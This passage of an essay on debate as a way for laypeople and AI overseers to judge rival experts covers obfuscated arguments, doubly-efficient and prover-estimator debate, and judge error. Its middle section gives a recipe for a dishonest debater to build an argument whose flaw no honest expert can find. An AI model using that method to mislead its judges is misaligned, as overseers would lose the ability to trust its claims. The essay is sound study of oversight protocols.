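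Brewer's twelve jurors face the same difficulty. They could settle the dispute about Wiles's proof by cross-examination if his supporters wrote it out in steps so small that checking one meant only comparing symbols. The jurors would not need to know number theory, though someone they trusted would have to confirm that the symbols expressed Fermat's claim. But mathematicians normally write proofs for one another and skip most of the small steps. If the critics pointed to a line in a proof like that, the jurors would again have to decide which mathematicians sounded more convincing.

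A checkable step also does not help a judge who has misunderstood the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, who could point to short passages from definitions on Wikipedia. They debated whether two classes of problems are probably equal. A layperson who was present misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater did not know what the layperson was thinking. The experimenters fixed this in a second debate by letting the judge ask questions.

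Finally, each expert has to want to win. The surgeon may earn a fee if he persuades the patient, but the second doctor may earn the same whatever the patient decides, and he may have to work with the surgeon next week. Opposing expert witnesses come closer to the game, because each side wants its own expert to prevail. But people who badly want to win will also pay for a polished manner, so the incentive the game needs also creates the market in demeanour. That incentive helps the novice only if she can check the claim on which the argument ends.

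Most experts have little practice arguing for something they know is false, though *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that lawyers, politicians and philosophers may be exceptions. An honest surgeon might therefore win against a colleague who is trying to mislead a patient for the first time, but not against a professional witness.

### What the novice must already believe

The judge in the game uses only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the experts' arguments. She ignores other experts' opinions and the two experts' credentials, interests in the outcome and track records. If nine more surgeons agree with the first, this makes no difference unless he can use their agreement in his argument. Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts shows clear signs of bias, and the novice has nothing else to go on, she should trust the other more. But in the game, an expert who badly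 wants to win is useful whichever side he is on.

But the patient needs the other sources again when she asks whether the theorem applies to her doctors. To rely on it, she must already believe that:

- one of the two answers is right;
- whichever doctor is right can find the winning replies and will use them;
- their disagreement will come down to something she can check;
- she will check it correctly, and will understand what depends on it.

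She must also believe the theorem. She would do better to follow the main argument herself than to take a mathematician's word for it, which would mean relying on another expert. The argument is short and requires no medical knowledge, so she can have direct justification for this part of the theory even if she never gets it for a claim about her nerve.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the doctors are competent and motivated, so the patient has to judge this from their credentials, track records and what she knows about their interests, as philosophers in Goldman's tradition recommend. But she needs less from this evidence than Goldman's novice does, because it doesn't have to favour either doctor. If both have the same qualifications and experience, comparing them doesn't help a novice decide which one to trust. Equal credentials are still useful in the debate game, because they suggest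 that whichever doctor is right knows the field well enough to defend the answer. They are weaker evidence that he can find the flaw in a colleague's argument while the patient waits.

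## Honest experts who cannot find the flaw

The debate theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, so Bob can always name the half of Alice's computation that contains a mistake. But a doctor who knows that a colleague's conclusion is false may not know which half of the argument contains the mistake. Debate researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of the theory still holds when it does.

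When Alice and Bob argued about the primes below one million, Bob won because he knew the true count in every range. Now suppose he knows only the total, 78,498, which he looked up in a table with no figures for smaller ranges. Alice has claimed 78,499. When she splits the range in half, her count for one half must be too high, and Bob has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, Alice can win. He has to guess right twenty times in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,048,576. He would need about a million debates to have a good chance of catching her, and with that much work he could have tested every number himself.

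Alice doesn't have to know where her mistake is either. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones with a rule of thumb. Alice adds 64 to the true total, estimates the two halves of the range, and adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to her total. Each time Bob guesses which half contains the error, the excess in the half he picks is on average 50% of the previous excess. After ten halvings, the range contains fewer than 1,000 numbers, which both debaters can count, and the average excess is about 0.06. If the rule of thumb is accurate enough, the figure Alice then has to defend is probably true.

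### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem while testing debate with people. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most readers. The debaters had thought a good deal about physics, while the judges knew little about it. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

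At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater could often dodge questions or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument, and the debates remained unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then divided debates into rounds. In each round both debaters supported their side with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims, and the next round covered only one of the disputed objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute. Because some judges were inattentive, the team later accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

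These rules, together with cross-examination, made it harder to be evasive or ambiguous. They did not help when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and higher pressure should make the water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

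To prefer the argument about perpetual motion, the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. The rules were meant to let the judge decide a single small claim instead.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often deliberately make arguments whose flaw an honest expert could not find. As far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, but had no solution.

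They gave no figures for how often these arguments beat an honest debater. In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at writing them with practice.

### Arguments with a hidden mistake

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and it also meets three conditions:

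- A small number of mistaken steps make the argument invalid.
- It has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find one of the mistakes.
- Neither debater knows where the mistakes are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The primes are very hard to find, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says it does. He reports the result of such a test and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never wrongly reports that a number has factors. Alice says it does not. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below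 X and none above X.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong but not which of her claims is false. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by asking about one X after another and halving the remaining range each time, which would take about a thousand right answers. For the example to work, Alice should limit both claims to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. This is enough because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Without this limit, Bob could use the fact that one of the two factors lies above the square root and the other below it.

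Alice can answer Bob in the same way, by saying that his proof must contain a mistake, although she cannot say where. If the judge asks for more detail and checks one small step, Bob's step will always be right, and Alice's will be wrong only in the rare case that the judge lands on a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail on this question. The proof that the test works is fairly short, so Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in it would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count against her. They are more worried about subjects in which the judge cannot make this comparison.

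### A recipe for obfuscation

They also give a general method for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would support your answer if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
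4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Do the same for each of these two statements, and keep going.

Sometimes the dishonest debater ends up defending something true. Otherwise, they collect false statements that the other side has let pass, and with enough of those they can easily defend a false answer.

The logic is easiest to see in a case with exactly one false step. Call the surgeon's conclusion F: the nerve will not recover without an operation. Suppose F is false, and the second doctor is sure of this because he has seen many similar patients. The surgeon makes two claims:

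- The nerve was already damaged a year ago (call this A).
- If A, then F.

Logicians count "if A, then F" as false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the surgeon's claims is false. If the nerve was already damaged a year ago, it is the second claim, and otherwise it is the first. Nobody examined the nerve then, so the second doctor cannot tell which claim to attack.

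The surgeon can then support each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that nobody can settle either. He supports A by claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". He does the same for "if A, then F", using C. Of the four new claims, exactly one is false.

| Is A true? | Are B and C true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
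| Yes | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
| No | B is true | If B, then A |
| No | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |

If A, B and C each have an even chance of being true, each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds one of the 1,024 claims is false.

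A patient would be right to distrust a doctor who talked like this. But in the physics debates, the supporting claims were about ordinary things like forces and volumes.

### What the judge sees

An honest argument can put the judge in nearly the same position. Its conclusion is true, but the argument is long, and a few mistakes anywhere in it would overturn it. The dishonest debater says that there are such mistakes but that he cannot find them. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no serious mistake, and another who says it probably does.

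Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each honest argument for two of their physics questions, and each partial argument already had about thirty claims. When the debaters disagreed about one of the smallest claims, the largest gap between their probabilities was about 100% versus 96%. That gap matters a great deal in a long argument, because thirty independent claims with a probability of 96% each have only a 29% chance of all being true, compared with 74% if each has a probability of 99%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

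If the patient accepted any argument in which the other doctor could not point to a mistake, a dishonest surgeon could win with an obfuscated argument, so the procedure would not be sound. If the patient instead rejected any argument long enough to hide a mistake, an honest doctor with a complicated case could never persuade her, so the procedure would not be complete.

She could do better if she knew how good the second doctor was at finding mistakes. If he would find a serious mistake nine times out of ten, his failure to find one multiplies the odds in favour of the surgeon's argument by ten. If he would find it only one time in twenty, the odds hardly change. Barnes and Christiano include this in their definition of the problem, which arises only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a rival would have found any mistake there was. Sometimes the honest debater does not know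 whether a rival would have found it, and sometimes they know from long experience that they cannot pass on.

A debater could also try to show that an argument is suspicious without finding the mistake in it. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice something suspicious, because arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, which she did not know well, she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and a judge is in this position in every field under debate.

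The judge also cannot insist that debaters give the reasoning that led them to their answer. An honest physicist may have used an intuitive shortcut. To persuade a layperson, she has to justify the shortcut or write out the long argument it replaced, which she may never have thought through.

### What debaters with limited powers can show

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters would not have that, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that expert knowledge would let debaters find their way through an astronomically long argument without reading all of it.

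*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how an expert's knowledge could shorten the explanation a novice needs. Suppose a surgeon's argument has 1,000 steps that another surgeon would understand, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a patient. Explaining everything would take a million steps. If the second surgeon can identify the wrong step, the first has to write out only his 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain the disputed one. But if both surgeons can see only that something is wrong somewhere, the second has to ask for explanations of one step after another, and in the worst case they need the full million steps.

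Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited powers, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. In complexity terms, they say that debaters limited to polynomial time can support only claims in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). MA is like NP except that the verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

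This isn't proved as a theorem about people, but the reasoning is simple. If the honest debater can find a mistake only by going through the steps, the argument must be short enough for him to do that. The other debater could then have written it out in full, and a careful reader could have checked all of it. Cross-examination can still save the judge a lot of work, but the experts have to go through everything.

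Barnes and Christiano allow one exception, for robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many mistakes. Later researchers have built protocols around this exception. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

The limit matters for laypeople because experts often know things for reasons they cannot write down. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are rightly 90% confident about far more questions than they could answer, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts' concepts make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. A surgeon who has followed hundreds of damaged nerves may be right to think that this one will recover. To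 justify his impression in a debate, he would have to go back through those hundreds of patients, most of whom he has probably forgotten. Hardwig thought that the expert has good reasons that the layperson lacks, but here the expert cannot give those reasons even when a rival challenges him to.

### Is obfuscation common?

In January 2021 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that these results did not discourage him much. He made three points.

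He first questioned how much the physics puzzles show. They are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. People who can solve a puzzle one way often cannot judge another way. The honest debaters may have failed because they did not know this kind of problem well enough, and a few weeks of practice might have let a good physicist spot the mistakes. The team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts.

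Ngo also pointed out that the debaters could not make predictions and test them. In his view, outside mathematics, people learned little from centuries of debate until they began to combine it with experiments. In the debate about the pipes, somebody could have turned on the water. Ngo's reply works well where a test is quick and cheap. If the second doctor predicts that an electrical test of the nerve will be normal tomorrow, the patient can check that prediction without finding the mistake in the surgeon's argument. But she will learn whether predictions about her recovery were right only after she has made her decision, and she can never observe what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

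Finally, he thought the team wanted too much. They hoped to learn everything an AI system knows, which nobody can do even with a cooperative person, since much human knowledge is tacit. He would be content with a method that reliably reveals part of it. Researchers already knew that debate fails on problems like breaking a code, and he thought the open question was how many of the important problems are like that. His standard is also fair for a patient, who needs help only with the question about her nerve, but that question may depend on tacit knowledge.

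In a discussion of how rare obfuscation is, a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that anyone building an obfuscated argument must spread the risk of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with the factors of a large number but may be hard on many other subjects, and it might be possible to recognise which ones. The commenter suggests trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see whether something prevents it.

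In reply, another participant says that mild forms of the problem are probably common. If someone asks for the best treatment, a doctor may suggest the best one he has thought of so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. But a rival with more time can often find the better treatment, and the judge can see whether the answer changes when one side gets more time. Factoring is different because partial work brings almost no reward. A debater who has searched half of the possible factors without success has nothing to show the judge.

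Nobody has measured how often obfuscation succeeds in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an experiment with AI debaters, explicitly leaves the problem untested.

### Proofs that nobody could settle

Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Kempe believed his proof, and its conclusion was later shown to be true, so this was not an obfuscated argument. But it shows that competent experts can miss the flaw in a fairly short argument for a decade.

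The dispute over the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, is closer to a debate. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of more than 500 pages, written in terms he had largely invented. For years many number theorists doubted it but could not name a mistake. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified a specific step they considered unjustified. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. Even then, an outsider could not settle the dispute by checking that step, because judging it required understanding the theory.

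Thomas Hales was in the opposite position when he announced a proof in 1998 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of oranges. The proof combined a long text with many computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. To a layperson, a correct proof that experts could not fully check would have looked much like a wrong one whose mistake they could not find. Hales and his colleagues removed the doubt in 2014, when they finished writing out the whole argument in steps small enough for a computer program to check each one.

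## Protocols for experts with limited powers

An honest expert can lose a debate because he lacks the time to find the mistake in a long argument. Theorists have proposed two main remedies. In doubly-efficient debate, the expert who makes a claim has to write out the whole argument so that a rival can go through it. In prover-estimator debate, the rival only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and does not have to find the mistake.

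### Writing out every step

The original debate theorem allows the honest debater an astronomical amount of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a patient person could, in principle, check the full solution step by step, the honest debater needs to do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and he wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge also does very little work, so they call the method doubly efficient.

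The simplest version assumes that human judgment always gives the same answer to the same question. As in the cross-examination about a computation with a million gates, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one, and the judge checks only that one. But some steps now call for human judgment. Alice predicts the answers to these, and the judge asks the human oracle at most one question.

For an argument with T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T. The logarithm adds a factor of about 20 when there are a million steps. The judge asks only one question, however long the argument is.

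For example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to collect the studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgment. Alice carries out the plan and records why she kept or dropped each study. If Bob objects to one of these decisions, people need to check only that study.

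Reasonable people will disagree about some of the studies, so a second version of the protocol treats each judgment as partly random. Suppose Alice predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in a study. The argument has to continue with one answer, and neither debater should get to choose it, so each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and treat the study as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. The result is random if either debater picked at random.

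Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's prediction is wrong. The judge then asks many raters the question and compares their answers with Alice's prediction. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts Alice's conclusion.

In this version the honest side wins at least three times in five, so the majority verdict of about 135 separate debates would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The number of questions for raters depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to their judgments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number K. If raters become slightly more or less likely to say yes, the probability of the conclusion can change by at most K times as much (a Lipschitz condition). The number of questions grows with K², but not with the length of the argument.

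Some arguments have a very large K. Suppose a conclusion requires raters to say yes to each of 1,000 questions. If they always do, the conclusion is certain, but if they say yes to each question 99.9% of the time, it holds only about 37% of the time. K is close to 1,000 here, so K² is about a million, and asking all 1,000 questions would take the judge less work than the protocol. In general, the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

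The theorem guarantees only that the number of questions does not grow with the length of the argument. The number can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers from raters, because the judge has to notice when Alice's figure is off by a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter analysis might reduce this a lot.

Writing the argument out takes the most work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that expert reasoning has a version a layperson could check, provided that both the expert's thinking and the layperson's judgment are computations. This relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, a widely held assumption that any physical process of computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can be impractical. If the length of the checkable version is the square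 of the original's, 100,000 steps of expert thought become ten billion.

Alice and Bob also have to predict human judgment accurately on every question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' power.

### Questions with a known answer

Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on, instead of asking for every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores this idea with factoring. Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factor in any of several ranges. Bob picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product, which he already knows. If the copy admits that it cannot tell, Alice probably could not tell about the original number either.

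The second doctor could do something similar by showing the surgeon old scans of patients whose recovery he himself had followed, and asking which nerves had healed without an operation.

The idea fails if Bob cannot make questions whose answers he already knows. Some puzzles ask for an input that a scrambling function turns into a string beginning with many zeros. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find one is to try inputs until one works, so Bob cannot prepare a puzzle with a known solution. The idea also fails if Alice can tell Bob's questions from the real one. She could then admit ignorance about his number and still claim to know about the original, just as a surgeon could say that this nerve is not like the ones on the old scans. Bob would have to show that the two questions are equally hard, and one of the researchers acknowledges in the discussion that they do not know how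 to state this similarity in a useful form.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

A programmer reviewing a colleague's code may be nearly sure that one enormous function is full of bugs without being able to point to any. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses this example to explain why a debate should let the honest side express doubt without locating the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the rules and proofs.

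Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks it is. A round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low.
2. She splits the claim into a few parts and states how its truth depends on them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. Alice scores if his new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named. If they contradict it in the other direction, she loses points.
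5. She picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person checks the remaining claim. Alice's score depends on how far off Bob's probability was, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The one who made the claim chooses where to look, whereas in ordinary debate the critic does.

Suppose the surgeon is the prover and the second doctor is the estimator. The surgeon claims that at least two of the three trials of his operation reported their results correctly. The patient can check a trial's report against the original records without medical knowledge, but she has time to check only one trial.

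First suppose that the surgeon knows all three trials are correct. The second doctor can admit this or try to mislead by giving the claim a probability of only 60%. The table shows the surgeon's average score in each case. The opening is worth at most 4/9 of a point, the consistency test 2/3 and the final check a whole point, so each stage counts one and a half times as much as the one before.

| Second doctor's estimates | Opening | Consistency | Patient's check | Total |
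|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, each trial 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Claim 60%, each trial 100% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Claim 60%, each trial 73% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the surgeon contradicts himself, because three sound trials would make the claim certain. In the third row, he is consistent only because he rates each trial at 73%, and the patient then finds that the trial he picks is correct. He cannot rate all three trials above 73% and stay consistent. In both cases, he loses 0.09 points by lying.

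Suppose that two of the three trials misreported their results. A colleague has told both doctors this, but not which two. The surgeon makes his claim anyway. The second doctor gives the claim a probability of 0 and each trial a one-third probability of being correct. These estimates are consistent, so the surgeon can gain points only in the final check. If he says that one of the trials deserves more than a third, he has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2/3 of a point and otherwise loses 1/3. If he says that it deserves less, he also breaks even. His average score is therefore 0, and the second doctor has beaten him without knowing which trials were wrong.

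### What the theorem guarantees

By the completeness result, a prover can secure a minimum average score, 0.44 in the example, if she can correctly answer every question that comes up in her own argument and the argument meets a condition called stability. This holds against every estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. Soundness does not require stability. Whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator who does not work much harder than she does can hold her average score to at most the same minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover who cannot find a stable argument for a true claim will therefore lose, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the safe side.

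The estimator succeeds because the prover cannot distinguish his probabilities from the true ones. The prover is the tester here, so his estimates need only pass the tests she can apply. This helps the honest side, unlike in the weather problem, where the novice was worse off because a forecaster who knew nothing could pass a fair test that he knew in advance.

To show that a modest estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that considers all possibilities equally likely. Whenever its estimates contain a systematic error that the prover's behaviour would reveal, they shift the estimates to remove the error. They prove that a limited number of shifts is enough. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each shift requires knowing the right answers, so they rely on training to turn AI systems into modest estimators.

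The estimator's work also rises steeply with the number of parts in each round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. The upper bound on his work contains a factor of 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, which explains why each split is limited to a few parts.

### Chains and redundant support

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cause only limited errors about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of coming out wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, no matter how the errors are correlated.

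If the estimator gives each of ten true claims a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's probability depends on how many of those claims the conclusion requires and on whether the mistakes tend to occur together.

| The conclusion needs | Probability if the parts are independent | Lowest possible probability | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten parts | 0.35 | 0 | 10 |
| Any six of the ten | 0.998 | 0.8 | 2 |
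| Any one of the ten | Almost 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first row is a chain, like a proof in which every line has to be right. Even if the ten parts are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the estimator instead supposes that exactly one part is false, and that each is equally likely to be false, he still rates every part at 0.9, but the conclusion has no chance of being true.

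An honest prover can do little about this. The estimator is completely wrong about her conclusion but only 0.1 wrong about each part, so with the stakes from the example of the three trials she would score 0.1 instead of 0.44. If the designers set the stakes for ρ = 10, she would come out ahead again, but her guaranteed average would be only 0.01 points, or 0.0001 with two more rounds. The designers cannot just write rules that favor her in such cases, because a liar whose chain contains one hidden mistake would produce the same estimates.

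If the conclusion needs only six of its ten parts to hold, the estimator has to claim that five fail together. When each part fails only one time in ten, this can happen at most one time in five. To make the conclusion look false, he therefore has to give some part a probability of 0.5 or lower, and the prover can point to that part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

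The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each part given the parts before it), while the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each part by itself). Three of the paper's authors found the error and repaired the proof.

The two definitions differ when mistakes are correlated. Suppose the conclusion needs two of three trials to be sound. If each trial has at most a 10% chance of being wrong regardless of the others, the conclusion fails at most 2.8% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, but mistakes occur in pairs, the conclusion can fail 15% of the time. The corrected condition also covers this second case, so it is harder for an argument to satisfy.

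Goldman's problem of counting heads illustrates the effect of shared mistakes, where nine surgeons who merely repeat a tenth surgeon's opinion add no evidence. Using the earlier definition, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a true claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument. But they left open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

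### Is stability too much to ask?

Barnes, who helped discover obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but found the paper's title "a bit misleading". In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she says that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. On her reading, stability rules out any argument in which errors can add up, including proofs that need every step. She also says that the difficulty was always to accept honest arguments that look obfuscated, since a judge can ensure soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

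Her comments were about the earlier definition, but the corrected one does not help with chains either. This matters for a patient because her surgeon's case for operating might well be a chain, in which every claim has to be true: the disc presses on the nerve, the pressure causes the pain, and an operation would relieve the pressure in time.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggests a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof would argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. The debaters would have to appeal to their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

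There are also reasons for optimism. Barnes thinks that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have offered more separate lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims are of two kinds. Debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. The surgeon's chain about the disc is neither kind, because it depends on every link and no computer can check the links.

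Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the mistake is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one AI system would. If the prover is much stronger, she can steer the debate in ways the estimator cannot defend against.

### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

All these protocols assume that the debaters know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Two debaters face a series of questions. For each one, the proposer gives and defends an answer, the responder replies, and both hear the judge's verdict. They never learn the right answer and have to work out the judge's rule from the verdicts alone. The paper measures how many wrong answers the proposer gives along the way.

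Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will differ from people mainly in computing power. They point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The general problem is thought to be intractable, and they suggest that AlphaFold succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins are like. A surgeon's advantage over her patient likewise comes from having seen many more nerves, rather than from doing a longer calculation.

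When debaters are learning, their goals affect whether they reach the right answer. In one example, the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer chooses between two arguments. If he uses the decisive one, the judge always gives the right answer. If he uses the other, the judge agrees with the responder. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive or which answer is right. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, and the responder agrees with him. The judge approves, so the proposer sees no reason to change and is wrong every time. If he picks his first answer and argument at random, this happens in one case out of four.

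A responder who wants to win would not go along with him, but the usual worst-case rating of strategies gives her no reason to object. Her worst case is a proposer who is right and argues perfectly, and she loses to him whatever she does, so all her strategies are rated equal. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses she could have avoided, which they call her regret. A responder who minimises regret contradicts every answer in this example, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before he finds the right answer.

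In another example, opposed debaters who both minimise regret can still be wrong half the time, whereas two who cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but they choose the ones that will teach them most about the judge. The model is also very sensitive to wrong verdicts. For some kinds of judge, each wrong verdict can cause several wrong answers, compared with about one in ordinary learning.

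### What a human expert would have to do

To use doubly-efficient debate, a surgeon would have to write out a complete case in steps that the patient could judge. At five minutes a step, a 2,000-step case would take him about four working weeks, and the second doctor would have to read it all. No surgeon can do this for one patient. The protocol makes more sense for documents that serve many people, such as treatment guidelines, or that experts write out in full anyway, such as contracts or itemised repair bills. A layperson could then rely on a rival expert who has read the whole document and can name any line he thinks is wrong.

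Prover-estimator debate needs less writing, but the surgeon has to know whether each part of his case is true, and he needs several lines of support that do not share the same mistakes. The second doctor has to know roughly what the surgeon knows, which is a lot to expect if he comes from another specialty. He also has to express his doubts as accurate probabilities, a skill he has had little chance to learn if he rarely hears how his patients fared.

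One patient would also learn little from one such debate. In the example of the three trials, the lying surgeon scored 0.67 points a third of the time, which is more than the honest surgeon's 0.44. A hospital that kept score over 100 patients could tell them apart, because the honest surgeon would have about 44 points and the liar almost certainly fewer than 15. The scoring could then benefit the patient by giving her surgeon a reason to be honest, even though her own debate told her little. This requires the hospital to run the scheme for many patients and the doctors to care about their scores.

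The learning model fits a surgeon less well because it assumes a single judge who gives many verdicts by a fixed rule. Each of a surgeon's patients is a new judge, who often makes only one decision, and the reasons that one patient finds decisive may not matter to the next.

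## Judges who get single steps wrong

In every protocol so far, a person settles the dispute by judging one small claim, and the theorems assume she judges it correctly. But people make mistakes about small claims too. Researchers disagree about whether a procedure can tolerate these mistakes, or whether a dishonest expert will find them and build his case on them.

Suppose a patient judges 99% of steps correctly. The chance that she judges every step of a sound 100-step argument correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If she rejected every argument in which some step looked wrong to her, she would reject most sound arguments of that length.

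A debate avoids this because the patient judges only the step in dispute. If her mistakes happen at random, her verdict is right 99% of the time, however many steps the argument has.

However, a patient who is right 99% of the time might always misjudge the same one step in a hundred. In a debate, the experts choose which step she judges, so if the surgeon's argument is sound, a dishonest rival can point to the step she misjudges and win every time. If the surgeon is dishonest, he can make the only false step in his argument one that she will wrongly accept, and an honest rival may then name the exact mistake and still lose.

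For example, suppose a nerve test is positive for 90% of patients with a damaged nerve and for 10% of the others. A patient tests positive, and the surgeon tells her there is a 90% chance that her nerve is damaged. Many people would accept this short step, but it is correct only if half of the people tested have a damaged nerve. If 50 in every 1,000 do, 45 of them test positive, along with 95 of the other 950, so only 32% of the people who test positive (45 of 140) have a damaged nerve.

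If the second doctor only says that the step is wrong, the patient may side with the surgeon. The second doctor does better to ask her to count the 45 and the 95, which she can do correctly. So her mistake hurts his case only if he can't make his point in a way that avoids it.

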